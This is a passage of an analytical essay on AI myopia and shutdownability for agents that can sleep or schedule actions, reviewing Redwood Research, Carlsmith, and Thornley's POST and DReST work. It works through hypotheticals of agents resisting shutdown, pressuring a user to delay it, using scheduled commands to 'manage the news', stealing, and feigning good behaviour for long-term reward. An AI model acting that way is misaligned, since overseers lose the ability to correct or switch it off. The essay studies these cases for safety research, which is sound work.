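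A planner that looks N steps ahead has the same weakness, because its horizon can last up to N times the longest possible step. If every call ends within Claude Code's default limit of two minutes, a 20-step horizon covers at most 40 minutes. If the agent can put off its next run by up to an hour, the same 20 steps can cover about 20 hours. If it can sleep for a week at a time, they can cover 20 weeks. If steps have no maximum length, even a one-step horizon can cover a year.

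A horizon measured in hours has the opposite gap. At plan A's pace of one call every 30 seconds, an agent can make 2,880 calls in 24 hours, which is enough for an elaborate scheme.

Which gap is more dangerous depends on how many actions and how much time a harmful plan needs. A horizon of N actions excludes plans that need more than N actions, and a horizon of T hours excludes plans that need more than T hours. The password plan needs three actions and a week, so a 24-hour horizon excludes it but a 20-call horizon doesn't. A break-in that needs 500 calls would take just over four hours at plan A's pace, so only the 20-call horizon excludes it. A developer worried about both kinds of plan would want both limits.

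| What the agent cares about | Plan A's result | Plan B's result | Plan C's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current step | Only at the last call | Only if one step includes the wait | No |
| The next 20 steps | Yes | Yes | Only if the agent runs again by then |
| The time until the session closes | Yes | Only if the session stays open | No |
| The next 24 hours | Yes | No | No |

Some researchers hope for an agent that cares about only one of its actions. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay that the AI safety organization published in January 2026, describes a family of AIs whose goal is to do well by the standards of training. A "reward-on-the-episode seeker" wants high reward for the whole episode. A "return-on-the-action seeker" cares about the return on its current action, which is the sum of discounted rewards from that action onwards:

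G_t = r_t + γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + …

An agent like this can still plan far ahead. According to Redwood Research, language models usually receive a single reward at the end of an episode, so each action's return equals that reward. In plan B, submitting the job, sleeping and reading the result would each have a return of 100, so the agent would carry out the plan like any other reward-seeker. The hope is that the agent is safer because each action is chosen for its own goal, with no built-in commitment to the goals of the others. Taking over with a single action would be nearly impossible, according to the essay, but actions might still collude.

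That claim is plausible for an action that does little, such as reading a file. But one call can also start a script that performs thousands of operations, or schedule other agents to run over the following month. A horizon measured in the agent's own actions doesn't limit the activity those actions set off while the agent is waiting or after it has stopped running.

### Two concepts of an episode

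Researchers often use the episode as the unit of myopia, since reward usually comes once per episode. Carlsmith, in *Two Concepts of an "Episode"*, warns that the word has two meanings. The "intuitive episode" is a natural-seeming stretch of behaviour, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, that developers call an episode and reward at the end. The "incentivized episode" is the stretch of time after an action over which training directly pressures the model to optimize. Developers can choose the intuitive episode, but the incentivized episode depends on how the training works, and they may misjudge it.

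His example is a training run that starts on January 1 and ends on July 1. The incentivized episode may be much shorter than six months, but it can't be longer, because no update to the model could have depended on consequences that came more than six months after an action. This limit is in calendar time, so it stays the same however many steps the agent takes or however often it sleeps. The limit is tighter for actions late in the run. If the agent carries out plan C on June 28, the command takes effect after training has ended, so it can't influence any update.

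The two kinds of episode can differ when one episode affects the next. Carlsmith imagines an agent that can take a reward of 1 for itself each day or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. Developers who call each day an episode might expect training to produce selfish agents, but whether it does depends on the algorithm. Carlsmith cites experiments by David Krueger and colleagues in which some methods led simple agents to cooperate across days.

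A second layer of selection can also lengthen the incentivized episode. If developers train 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each and keep the one that does best in the last game, an agent that sacrificed early games to win the last one would have an advantage, even if each ordinary update depended on only a single game. Similarly, a company might try several versions of its LLM agent and keep the one whose users are happiest a month later. Plan C's effect would then influence which version the company kept, even though every training session ended within minutes. Carlsmith expects this kind of selection to be much weaker, in many cases, than the direct updates.

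A single token is a poor choice of episode for a related reason. Although a language model learns by predicting the next token, Carlsmith points out that training also rewards internal computation at one position that helps with predictions at later ones. Treating each token as an episode would therefore underestimate how far ahead training pushes the model to prepare.

### What a deferred result does to the episode

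For an agent that waits, the length of the incentivized episode depends mostly on when training computes the reward. Carlsmith has in mind a sequence in which the model acts, the consequence occurs, and an update then depends on that consequence. In plan B, the agent submits the job at hour 0 and the result is ready at hour 48. The table shows how far past submission the incentivized episode extends under five ways of rewarding this plan, if nothing else carries rewards from one episode to another.

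| How training rewards plan B | Reach of the incentivized episode |
|---|---|
| A grader scores the transcript when the agent goes to sleep | Until the sleep begins |
| Training waits for the job's result and rewards every call | At least 48 hours |
| Training waits, but rewards only the run that reads the result | Until the sleep begins |
| A grader predicts the job's result when the agent goes to sleep | Until the sleep begins, by Carlsmith's definition |
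| The user rates the filter a month later, and the rating rewards every call | At least a month |

The transcript up to the sleep could be identical in all five cases, so only the training code would reveal the horizon.

Redwood Research defines an episode as a set of actions that share reward with the current action, and notes that this set need not match a transcript. Work from many transcripts can share one reward. A single conversation can also contain two episodes, as when a model does a task and then receives a separate reward for confessing its mistakes. By this definition, plan B is one episode if the run that submitted the job and the run that read its result share a reward based on that result, however long the gap between them.

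The predicting grader is a less clear case than it appears in the table. Carlsmith leaves predictions out of his definition, but he observes that a perfect predictor would produce exactly the same updates as waiting for the real consequence. A good grader could therefore train an agent to care about hour 48 without anyone waiting until then.

Developers have a practical reason to prefer such shortcuts, since real waiting would make every attempt at plan B take two days. They could also simulate the wait by having a sleep command return at once, with the date moved forward and a made-up result for the job. Training then rewards the agent for an outcome 48 simulated hours away, although only seconds have passed. A six-month training run could contain centuries of simulated waiting, so the calendar limit in Carlsmith's example applies only to real-world consequences.

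### Why isolation matters more when agents wait

Plan C shows both the appeal and the drawback of an episodic horizon. An agent that cares only about the current episode has no reason of its own to schedule a command for next week. It also has no reason to refuse if a user asks for a harmful one, since the harm falls outside the episode too. But as Carlsmith notes, a company that trains a model to be harmless wants it to refuse to help with a bomb even if nobody will set it off for a decade. The company may train the model on short conversations, but it wants the model to care about harm far in the future.

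How much an agent can achieve within an episode also depends on its connections to the outside world. Sleeping for 48 hours gains it nothing on a sealed computer where nothing else is happening, but if it can hire people, start jobs on other machines or send messages, those people and machines can work while it sleeps. An agent with such connections, three calls and a week may be able to do more than a sealed one with thousands of calls. For the end of the episode to act as a boundary, developers would also have to prevent the agent's output from having effects that increase its reward before then, for instance by letting nobody act on the output until they had finalized the reward.

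After training, the agent's beliefs, rather than the training code, determine what it treats as an episode. Redwood Research argues that the risk from a reward-on-the-episode seeker depends on how long it thinks its episode is once it has access to dangerous tools. If its reward comes as soon as it has built one training environment, it has almost no chance to take over first, but if it regards its whole deployment as one episode, a takeover could be its best way to secure a high reward. An agent that keeps its context through a two-day sleep has some reason to think, when it wakes, that the same episode is still running.

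Redwood Research's May 2026 essay *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests assigning such agents small tasks. It contrasts "advance the frontier of AI capabilities" with a limited project that has a small share of the budget. A small task leaves less room for ambitious subversion, but it isn't necessarily short. Retraining a spam filter, for example, is a small task that still gives the agent two days.

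### Short training and long-term goals

All of this concerns what training rewards, which may differ from the agent's goals. *Open Problems with Myopia* says that myopic training doesn't guarantee myopic cognition. In other words, an agent with a short optimization horizon can have a long horizon of concern.

Carlsmith gives the example of a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes. It could learn the goal of collecting gold coins over all time, because a model with that goal might collect just as many in every ten-minute episode. Similarly, evolution has run for only a few billion years, so it can't have selected people for their effects a trillion years from now, but some people care about the very distant future. A model with the long-term goal could even do better in training, if leaving out the time limit makes the goal simpler and frees some of the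 model's capacity for finding coins.

Waiting adds an ambiguity to this example. If a model never sleeps during training, its behaviour might equally fit a goal that ends after ten minutes, after 20 calls or when the session closes, because all three end at about the same moment. Training can't favour one of these goals over another if they never lead to different behaviour. Their effects differ only once the model gets a sleep command. A model with the ten-minute goal then has no use for a long sleep, but one with the 20-call goal may plan months ahead.

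*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case of this kind of ambiguity, in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a game level. Because the coin was always there, the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. To avoid a similar confusion between hours and calls, a developer who wanted a horizon in hours would probably need training episodes in which the two diverge, some with long sleeps and few calls and others with many calls in a short time.

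There are also reasons to expect short episodes to produce short-term goals. In Carlsmith's coin example, the model could ignore everything after ten minutes without any penalty. Redwood Research adds that a model with a secret long-term goal has to keep working out that good behaviour in training serves the goal, and that this reasoning might gradually disappear if it never changes what the model does in training. The supposed simplicity of long-term goals is a reason to expect the opposite, and neither essay includes a measurement of which effect is stronger.

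A model might also start out myopic and change later. Redwood Research suspects that if a mostly myopic agent has even a slight long-term goal, reflection will tend to favour that goal, because a goal such as "maximize current reward" gives the agent little reason to preserve it for the future. The essay describes a related effect in agents that want influence over how the model behaves in deployment. Once such an agent has all the influence it can get in the near term, a weak interest in the long term may start to determine its choices. An agent waiting for a job to finish is often in a similar position, since it can gain little until then.

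Redwood Research worries that if one run of a model adopts an ambitious goal, it could pass the goal to other runs through memory files, shared context or code. An agent that writes itself instructions before every sleep, to carry its plan forward, has such a channel by design. The concern is speculative, but it implies that testing the agent's goals on the first day may reveal little about its goals on the thirtieth.

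### Myopic agents that act for the future anyway

In a second group of objections, the agent is myopic but might still give up reward now for the sake of later reward. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives the agent 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 points in the next. A myopic agent should press it. In the discussion below the essay, a reader objected that an action in one episode shouldn't affect the reward in another. The reply was that the example breaks this rule on purpose, because otherwise a hidden concern for the future would never show.

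Now suppose the agent believes that its predecessors reasoned exactly as it does. If every agent presses the button, each one after the first gets 1 − 10 = −9 points. If none does, each gets 0. The agent may conclude that its own refusal makes it likely that its predecessor also refused, which would leave it 9 points better off than if both had pressed. This reasoning, which philosophers call superrationality, leads an agent that cares only about today to act as if it also cared about tomorrow.

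Superrational reasoning is more natural for a sleeping agent than for most others. The runs before and after the sleep use the same model and much of the same text, so the agent in each run has good reason to expect the agent in the other to think the same way. If developers treat the runs as separate episodes to keep the agent myopic, superrationality could still lead it to act as though they were one episode.

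Uncertainty about time can have a similar effect. In another version of the example, pressing the button takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that doesn't know which step it is in will refuse to press if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000, because its expected loss would exceed the 1 point it gains. Such uncertainty is common when agents can wait, since an LLM agent may resume without knowing how long it has waited.

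The essay's main suggestion is a deliberately "dumb decision theory", under which an agent would never cooperate with copies of itself or doubt its own position. A reader doubted that anyone could control a model's beliefs that precisely. Training may produce some of this behavior. As Carlsmith understands it, ordinary policy-gradient training, which makes rewarded actions more likely, teaches agents to take today's reward even when they could help tomorrow's agent. But that holds only for situations like those in training, and an agent that never slept in training has not been taught to favor its current run over later ones.

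*Open Problems with Myopia* also notes that for any sequence of actions, one can construct a myopic goal that fits it. For example, an agent could myopically want not to press the button. Myopia alone is therefore never enough to show that an agent is safe, although the essay describes the more contrived goals as unlikely in practice.

### When a longer horizon reduces harm

Myopia can also cause harm, as Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They study AI systems that influence what people want, and they extend the MDP so that the system's actions can change the person's reward function. The objective they examine most closely scores each step by the person's reward function at that step. Earlier researchers disagreed about whether short horizons make unwanted influence more or less likely, and Carroll and colleagues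 explain the disagreement by separating three effects.

A shorter horizon prevents some kinds of influence. If changing a person's mind takes at least N steps, an agent with an optimization horizon shorter than N can't carry out the change during training, so training can't reward the change.

A shorter horizon can also make influence not worthwhile. In one of their examples, a recommender system can turn a man, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points for the first conspiracy video because Bob dislikes it, but earns 100 for each later one because he has changed. Influencing Bob is therefore worthwhile for any horizon longer than two steps. They prove a general version for settings with two possible sets of preferences and a permanent, predictable switch between them. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step after the switch than it ever could before, then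 with a long enough horizon every optimal policy causes the switch. This is because a one-off loss matters less as the number of later steps grows.

The third effect that Carroll and colleagues describe is an argument against myopia. Clickbait gets more clicks now, but it disappoints users, who then trust the recommendations less. A system with a one-step horizon always chooses clickbait because the loss of trust comes after that step. With a longer horizon, the system takes the loss into account, and its best policy is to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues report that this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

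All the steps in their model are equally long, so the three effects need reconsidering when an agent can wait. Some influence depends on the number of messages, and a limit on steps prevents it. Other influence depends on how much time passes. An agent that sends someone three friendly messages a week apart needs five calls, three to send the messages and two to sleep, but it has two weeks to build trust. That plan would fit within a ten-step limit but not a one-day limit.

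Measuring the horizon in steps can miss the harm done by clickbait. Suppose users regret their evening only the next morning. If 100 recommendations fit into one evening, a horizon of 100 recommendations may end before the regret begins, while a horizon of two recommendations on consecutive days would include it. Adding steps to a horizon therefore doesn't reliably make an agent take account of slow damage.

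Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive for influence. Their result concerns optimal behaviour in small formal models and doesn't show how often trained language models fall into each case. But it does undermine the assumption that the shortest horizon is always the safest, whichever unit is used to measure it.

### Using short-sighted agents for long projects

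Even if myopia makes agents safer, people may not want myopic agents. Companies care about next year's profit, and Carlsmith expects strong incentives to train AIs for long-term goals. He thinks AIs without such goals could still do much useful safety research, because finding bugs in code or running a short experiment requires no goals beyond the task.

He also argues that a short-sighted agent can help with a long project. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars, legally and ethically, by the end of next year. They can recognize good next steps but can't think of them. An AI that wants only approval for its latest suggestion may do best by suggesting steps that really lead to that goal. Its planning depth is then about a year, but its horizon of concern ends with the approval. It has no stake in the billion dollars, so it has less reason to seize power during the year.

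Richard Ngo, another writer on AI safety, uses the same fact to object to myopic training. If the person giving feedback estimates long-term consequences, the AI can earn the most reward by predicting them too. Someone might score each change to the spam filter by how much spam they expect it to stop over the next three months. The score arrives within minutes, but training rewards the ability to plan three months ahead, and perhaps the habit of aiming at outcomes that far away. Carlsmith agrees that short-term feedback can produce a model that really pursues long-term profit. The two positions differ mainly over whether the model ends up aiming for the approval or the outcome.

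The evaluator is a weak point in either case. *Open Problems with Myopia* adapts an example from Ngo in which an AI plans to write a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. A supervisor who reads the novel may be persuaded by it, and one who doesn't read it can't judge how it will affect other readers. MONA, a published method, relies on this kind of approval. As Filan (2025) summarizes it in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, MONA optimizes each action myopically against a human's sense of whether the action is good.

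Carlsmith lists further doubts about his own proposal: some tasks may be too hard for people to check, developers may fail to produce short-term goals, and agents with long-term goals may perform better. He also agrees that a powerful short-sighted agent could be fairly easy to turn into a dangerous long-term optimizer. Scheduled wake-ups might be enough to do this. If a program ran the agent every morning, gave it the previous day's notes and prompted it for the next step towards a fixed goal, the combined system would pursue that goal for years, even though no single run planned past noon.

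A myopic agent may also do careless work on questions whose answers arrive late. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting*, published in April 2026, deals with models that care only about results that can be checked soon after they answer. Its solution is a chain of forecasts in which the model predicts what it will predict at the next date. Each forecast determines the reward for the one before it, and the real outcome determines the reward for the last.

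To forecast how much spam will get through in 12 weeks, the agent could make one forecast a week, each scored against the next week's forecast. No reward would then take longer than a week to arrive, although the first forecast concerns an event three months away. The relevant delay here is in calendar time. A model that slept through the 12 weeks would reach the outcome in a single step, but the outcome would still come 12 weeks after its forecast. One weakness of the chain is that a bad forecast in week six gives week five's forecast a bad standard to match.

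### Rewards that arrive long after the action

An agent that cares only about its reward for the current episode has a short horizon only if that reward soon becomes final. Developers who discover months later that the agent cheated could lower the reward for that episode and train the agent on the correction. An agent that anticipated this would have to think months ahead, even though it cared only about the reward for the current episode. The same would be true if someone else might raise the reward later.

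In February 2026, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research published a post asking whether reward-seekers will respond to distant incentives. Redwood Research summarized the concern three months later. Rewarding a past action takes very few resources, so whichever person or AI ends up in power could reward the models that helped. A reward-seeker that expects this might work against its developers today, even if it has never had contact with whoever would reward it. The essay calls the scenario plausible but quite uncertain.

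Redwood Research distinguishes myopia in steps from myopia in calendar time. It describes an agent that cares about only one action as more myopic "with respect to RL timesteps", the steps of reinforcement learning. It also notes that agents that are not myopic in calendar time might behave like schemers (AIs that feign good behaviour in pursuit of long-term power) because they expect a later AI to take over and reward them. An agent can therefore be as short-sighted as possible in steps and still act for the sake of an event years away.

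Redwood Research expects many reward-seeking agents to also be short-sighted in calendar time, because their rewards in training depended only on fairly immediate consequences. Such agents would be less likely to sabotage the safety of future models. There would be less reason to expect short-sightedness if developers started to reward agents for results that take months. Redwood's essay proposes using some long-term measurements as incentives, and acknowledges that these could make an AI more open to long-term manipulation by outsiders.

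Software can limit these delays. Redwood Research suggests that a system in which one AI monitors another might not keep the monitor's transcripts, so that nobody can later train on them and reward the monitor for overlooking misconduct. If a company deleted transcripts after 30 days, an agent that knew this could expect no direct reward for an action more than 30 days after taking it, though someone with enough computing power might try to recreate the situation. The developers would also lose the chance to correct the agent for misconduct they discover later.

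Whether current models respond to distant rewards is an empirical question. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, test for reward-seeking by giving models contrasting beliefs and checking whether they side with the grader or with another authority. This gives evidence about whether a model seeks reward, but not about how long it would wait for it. To measure that, a test would have to vary the delay in days separately from the number of steps, since a model that ignores a reward 500 calls away might still act to get one that arrives after a single long sleep.

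## Shutdown proposals that depend on how long an agent runs

An agent with unfinished work has a reason to resist shutdown. Myopia removes that reason only for work beyond the agent's horizon. Other proposals change the agent's preferences about how long it runs. The simplest is a shutdown timer, which makes the agent prefer to shut down after a set period. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) doubt that any period is both long enough for useful work and short enough to be safe.

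Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, instead proposes training the agent not to care when shutdown comes. Making it value a short run and a long run equally isn't enough, because a small improvement to the long run would make the agent prefer that run and perhaps resist shutdown, and a small improvement to the short run might make it seek shutdown. Developers would have to keep the two exactly balanced in every situation. Thornley therefore wants the agent to have no preference between the two runs even when one of them is improved.

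### Preferences only between runs of the same length

The proposal is called POST, for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. A trajectory here is a possible life of the agent up to shutdown, and its length is the time until shutdown. POST has two conditions:

1. The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. The agent has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

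"Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it would choose at random. Thornley gives the example of someone who might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but would always choose mint with chips over plain mint. A POST agent likewise keeps choosing at random between a shorter and a longer run, however much the longer one is improved.

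An agent that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would not be safe. Thornley replies that every real action leaves some chance of every trajectory length, so a competent agent chooses between lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories. Two lotteries count as same-length if they give nonzero probability to exactly the same lengths, even if one makes early shutdown 99% likely and the other 1%. The agent can therefore prefer resisting shutdown to allowing it, or the reverse, and the rest of the argument is meant to show that it prefers to allow it.

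### From POST to an agent that accepts shutdown

The argument has three steps, each with its own assumptions:

1. POST implies that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. This requires that its preferences never run in a circle and that it never prefers one lottery to another without preferring some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. A third condition covers lotteries whose lengths partly overlap. If the agent has any preferences between these, it must also prefer a lottery that is almost certain to turn out better and never turns out worse.
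2. An agent that lacks a preference between outcomes won't pay to make one of them more likely, just as a customer who doesn't mind which flavour a wheel picks won't bribe the shop to bias the wheel. Together with the first step, this gives Neutrality: the agent never pays to shift probability between lengths.
3. If resisting shutdown always has some cost, whatever the length turns out to be, a neutral agent never resists. This also assumes that the agent never picks an option when it prefers another available one.

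Thornley illustrates the result with an agent that wants only paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip and has a 10% chance of surviving to make two more. If it resists, it loses the first paperclip but has a 90% chance of surviving to make two. Resisting yields 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing yields 1.2, so an agent that maximizes the expected number of paperclips resists. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each run length. Allowing shutdown yields more paperclips in both a short run (1 rather than 0) and a long run (3 rather than 2), so the neutral agent allows it.

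Thornley assumes that resisting shutdown takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used to pursue its goals, and thinks this is true in almost all situations.

Neutrality doesn't settle choices in which one option is better for short runs and the other for long runs. For these, Thornley derives Neutrality+, under which the agent chooses lottery X over lottery Y if

Σ u_l(X) > Σ u_l(Y)

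Here u_l(X) is the expected utility of X if the run has length l, and the sum is over a finite set of possible lengths. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear in the formula. The derivation assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility among lotteries of the same length, that its preferences are transitive, and that two equally good lotteries stay equally good when each is mixed with the same third one. Developers also have to use training to set how much a gain at one length counts against a gain at another.

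A neutral+ agent can still invest. If it can take $1 now or $3 at the next timestep, it adds the amount it would have if shut down before the next timestep to the amount it would have if shut down after it. This gives 1 + 1 for the first option and 0 + 3 for the second, so it waits for the $3. It acts like an ordinary maximizer that is certain it can't affect when shutdown comes.

Thornley's earlier essay *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) used a principle called Timestep Dominance instead. One lottery timestep-dominates another if, for every timestep, its expected total utility is at least as high if shutdown occurs at that timestep, and for at least one timestep it is higher. The agent must prefer the dominating lottery. This principle is close to Neutrality, but Thornley proposed training agents on it directly, by giving lower reward for dominated choices.

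### The DReST reward function

To produce random choices between lengths, Thornley and colleagues designed a reward function called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent goes through the same environment many times, in a series called a meta-episode, without remembering its earlier attempts. In attempt i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, n is how often the agent has already chosen its current length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most it could collect at that length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one first. On the second attempt, the multiplier is 0.95 for another long run and 1.05 for a short one. Because the agent can't remember which length is due, its best policy is to choose at random and then collect as much as possible. Thornley and colleagues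 prove this for any meta-episode with more than one attempt.

They tested DReST in gridworlds, where an agent moves one cell at a time and collects coins. In the main gridworld, a run lasts four timesteps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The best coin is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward, using a simple algorithm that stores its policy in a table.

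In April 2026, Cullen, Garland and colleagues extended the work in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They trained neural networks with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 others with unfamiliar designs. They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 multiple-choice prompts describing such a gridworld and tested it on 1,000 prompts with larger coin values.

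Both papers report a usefulness score and a neutrality score. Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length, which is 0 if it always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses two lengths equally often.

| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, DReST |
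|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table-based, one gridworld | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| PPO, new gridworlds | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| A2C, new gridworlds | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, new prompts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

DReST made the neural networks more useful in new gridworlds, which surprised Cullen and colleagues. They suspect that random choice reduces overfitting. In real tasks, developers may not know m, the most an agent could achieve at each length, so Thornley and colleagues left it out in one gridworld. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither length's coin was worth more than ten times the other's.

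These scores show that a model chooses randomly between lengths, not that it accepts shutdown. Cullen and colleagues came closer to testing acceptance with 100 prompts in which the language model could influence a human overseer to delay shutdown. In their example, influencing the overseer lowers the payoff from 21 coins to 8 if shutdown comes early and from 46 to 30 if it comes late, but makes late shutdown much more likely. The ordinary model influenced the overseer in 91% of cases and the DReST model in 47%.

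The drop is large, but a neutral agent would never choose influence in the example, because it is worse at both lengths. A rate of 47% is also about what choosing between the two answers at random would produce, so the model may have learned only to guess on this kind of question. Cullen and colleagues leave a proper test of Neutrality+ to future work.

### What the papers count as length

| Work | Length in the definition | Length in the experiments |
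|---|---|---|
| *The Shutdown Problem* | Time until someone presses the shutdown button, divided into timesteps | No experiments |
| Thornley and colleagues | Time until shutdown | Timesteps in a gridworld |
| Thornley | Number of timesteps until shutdown, with one action in each | No experiments |
| Cullen and colleagues | Time until shutdown | Timesteps in a gridworld; no unit in the language-model prompts |

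The definitions alternate between time and timesteps. This makes no difference in a gridworld, because every move takes one timestep, even a move into a wall that leaves the agent where it was. The language model picks one of several described plans rather than acting over time, and the prompt's only description of the button is that it "increases the time that you have to act".

Thornley doesn't say how long a timestep lasts. If each action takes one timestep, as in an ordinary MDP, a 48-hour blocking call adds only one timestep to a run. None of the four works discusses agents that sleep for long periods, so applying their definitions to such agents is extrapolation.

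### "Same length" for an agent that can wait

Suppose the user shuts the agent down as soon as its plan is complete, and each call is one step. Plan A (patching the spam filter by hand) and plan B (retraining it) have different lengths in both units, so a POST agent would choose between them at random, even though plan A is worth 60 and plan B is worth 100. Small changes to the plans can make them the same length in one unit but not in the other.

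| Pair of trajectories | Steps | Wall-clock time | Can the agent have a preference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A; plan B with one sleep | 20; 3 | 10 minutes; 48 hours | No, in either unit |
| Plan A; plan B with 18 sleeps of 2 hours 40 minutes | 20; 20 | 10 minutes; 48 hours | Only if length is in steps |
| Plan A, then a sleep until hour 48; plan B with one sleep | 21; 3 | 48 hours; 48 hours | Only if length is in hours |
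| Plan B with one sleep; plan B with hourly checks | 3; 50 | 48 hours; 48 hours | Only if length is in hours |

In the last row, an agent that counts steps has to choose at random between sleeping until the job finishes and checking on it 48 times, even if the checks waste money.

These are choices between certain outcomes. If shutdown could instead come at any point, the agent compares the plans separately for each length. Counted in steps, plan B is worth 100 for every length from three steps up, while plan A is worth nothing below 20 steps and 60 from 20 steps up. Plan B is never worse, so Neutrality requires it, even if the job takes a year and the user closes the session every evening. If shutdown comes during the sleep, the run has lasted fewer than three steps, and plan A would have achieved nothing in that many steps either.

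If length is counted in hours, plan A is better for any shutdown between ten minutes and 48 hours, and plan B is better after that. Neutrality leaves the choice open. Under Neutrality+, the choice depends on the weights given to different lengths, which are fixed in training. The agent picks plan B if lengths of at least 48 hours have more than 60% of the total weight given to lengths of at least ten minutes.

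The unit also determines whether the agent resists shutdown. Suppose it has submitted plan B's job, which will install the new filter at hour 48 if the session is still open. The user has a 90% chance of shutting the agent down at hour 24, and otherwise will do so just after hour 48. The agent has time for one call before it sleeps. It can tidy up a file, which is worth 1, or send a message pressuring the user to wait, which reduces the chance of shutdown at hour 24 to 10%.

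| Call before the sleep | Value if shutdown comes at hour 24 | Value if shutdown comes after hour 48 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy up a file | 1 | 101 | 11 |
| Pressure the user | 0 | 100 | 90 |

An agent that is neutral about hours tidies the file, because that option is better in both columns. But every outcome has the same number of steps, since in each one the agent submits the job, makes one call and sleeps. An agent that is neutral only about steps can therefore choose by expected value and pressure the user. It would satisfy POST and still try to postpone its shutdown by a day.

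The proof holds whatever unit length is measured in, because it works for any way of sorting trajectories into groups, provided that the agent lacks preferences between groups and that resisting shutdown leaves it worse off within each group. But an agent that is neutral about length in one unit isn't guaranteed to be neutral about it in another. People who want to switch an agent off on a particular day need it to be neutral about clock time.

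Training for that would be harder than training in a gridworld. DReST works only if the agent can't tell its attempts apart, and an agent that can read the date could choose short runs on even days and long runs on odd ones, without any randomness. Developers would have to hide or reset the clock. They would probably also have to simulate the waiting, since 32 two-day runs in sequence take 64 days. Because Neutrality+ assumes a finite number of lengths, they would have to round the times. If they rounded lengths down to the hour, the agent might still give something up to move its shutdown from 2:05 to 2:55.

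### Sleep as a way to change length

If the user shuts the agent down at a fixed time of day, sleeping reduces the number of steps before shutdown and frequent polling increases it, but neither changes the run's length in hours. If the harness instead ends the run after 20 calls, sleeping makes the run last more hours without changing the number of steps.

A neutral agent won't give up anything to make such changes, but an agent with no other work gives up nothing by blocking until its job finishes. If the harness can't deliver a shutdown signal during a blocking call, this sleep delays shutdown. Thornley discusses a similar case, in which an agent builds a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. He calls this accidental resistance and recommends several independent ways to shut the agent down. One of these should be able to stop a sleeping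 agent's process without waiting for the call to return.

Thornley argues that a neutral robot, which doesn't care how long it runs, can still avoid walking into traffic if shutdown means receiving a specific signal. He counts "never" as one of the possible lengths. In his example, a robot that will receive the signal at timestep 5 can cross a busy road at once, with an expected utility of 2, or wait one timestep for the cars to pass, with an expected utility of 3. Both options have the same length, so it waits. By this definition, a crash during a two-day sleep isn't a shutdown, and a neutral agent can take precautions against it. If no signal ever comes, plans A and B have the same length in any unit, and the agent is free to prefer plan B.

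### Other objections about length

Neutral agents can be reckless. Thornley describes one that can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing. Stealing makes early shutdown 99% likely, and early shutdown would cost the user another $100. The agent steals anyway, because stealing earns more whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley says people can then shut the agent down and retrain it not to steal. *The Shutdown Problem* argues that this recklessness is unavoidable, because an agent that gave up money to make early shutdown less likely would also give up money to disable its shutdown button.

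An agent that resists shutdown and survives may also take the length of its run as evidence that it is powerful and can achieve more than it thought. Resisting is then better for long runs, so Neutrality no longer rules it out. Thornley expects the effect to be small, for two reasons. Surviving without resisting is good news too, because it suggests that people will let the agent continue. And surviving after very little resistance would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put hardly any effort into resisting.

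The objection most relevant to agents that can schedule actions is "managing the news". A neutral agent may arrange in advance for something to block its shutdown if good news arrives. In Thornley's example, building a robot to do this raises the expected payoff of a long run from $2.50 to $3.33 and leaves that of a short run at $2. He replies that such arrangements use up resources. If the robot costs $1, a neutral+ agent doesn't build it.

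However, with both lengths weighted equally, the agent builds the robot whenever it costs less than about 42 cents. A scheduled command that waits for the news and then acts takes one call, which may cost far less. Thornley also expects neutral agents to choose the cheapest method and not try to hide it, so overseers who check the schedule could notice the command.

Agents might also create other agents that resist shutdown. Thornley answers that the easiest agent to create is an exact copy, which would be neutral too. A scheduled wake-up that reruns the same model produces such a copy. Each run would accept its own shutdown, but the schedule would keep starting new runs until someone deleted it.

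## Training experiments that change how far ahead reward counts

Developers can set an agent's optimization horizon by choosing which later rewards count toward an action during training. In a few experiments, researchers changed that horizon, or the training algorithm around it, and compared what the agents learned. None of these agents could wait for two days, so applying the results to plan B (retraining the spam filter with a 48-hour job) or to other waits is extrapolation.

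### MONA

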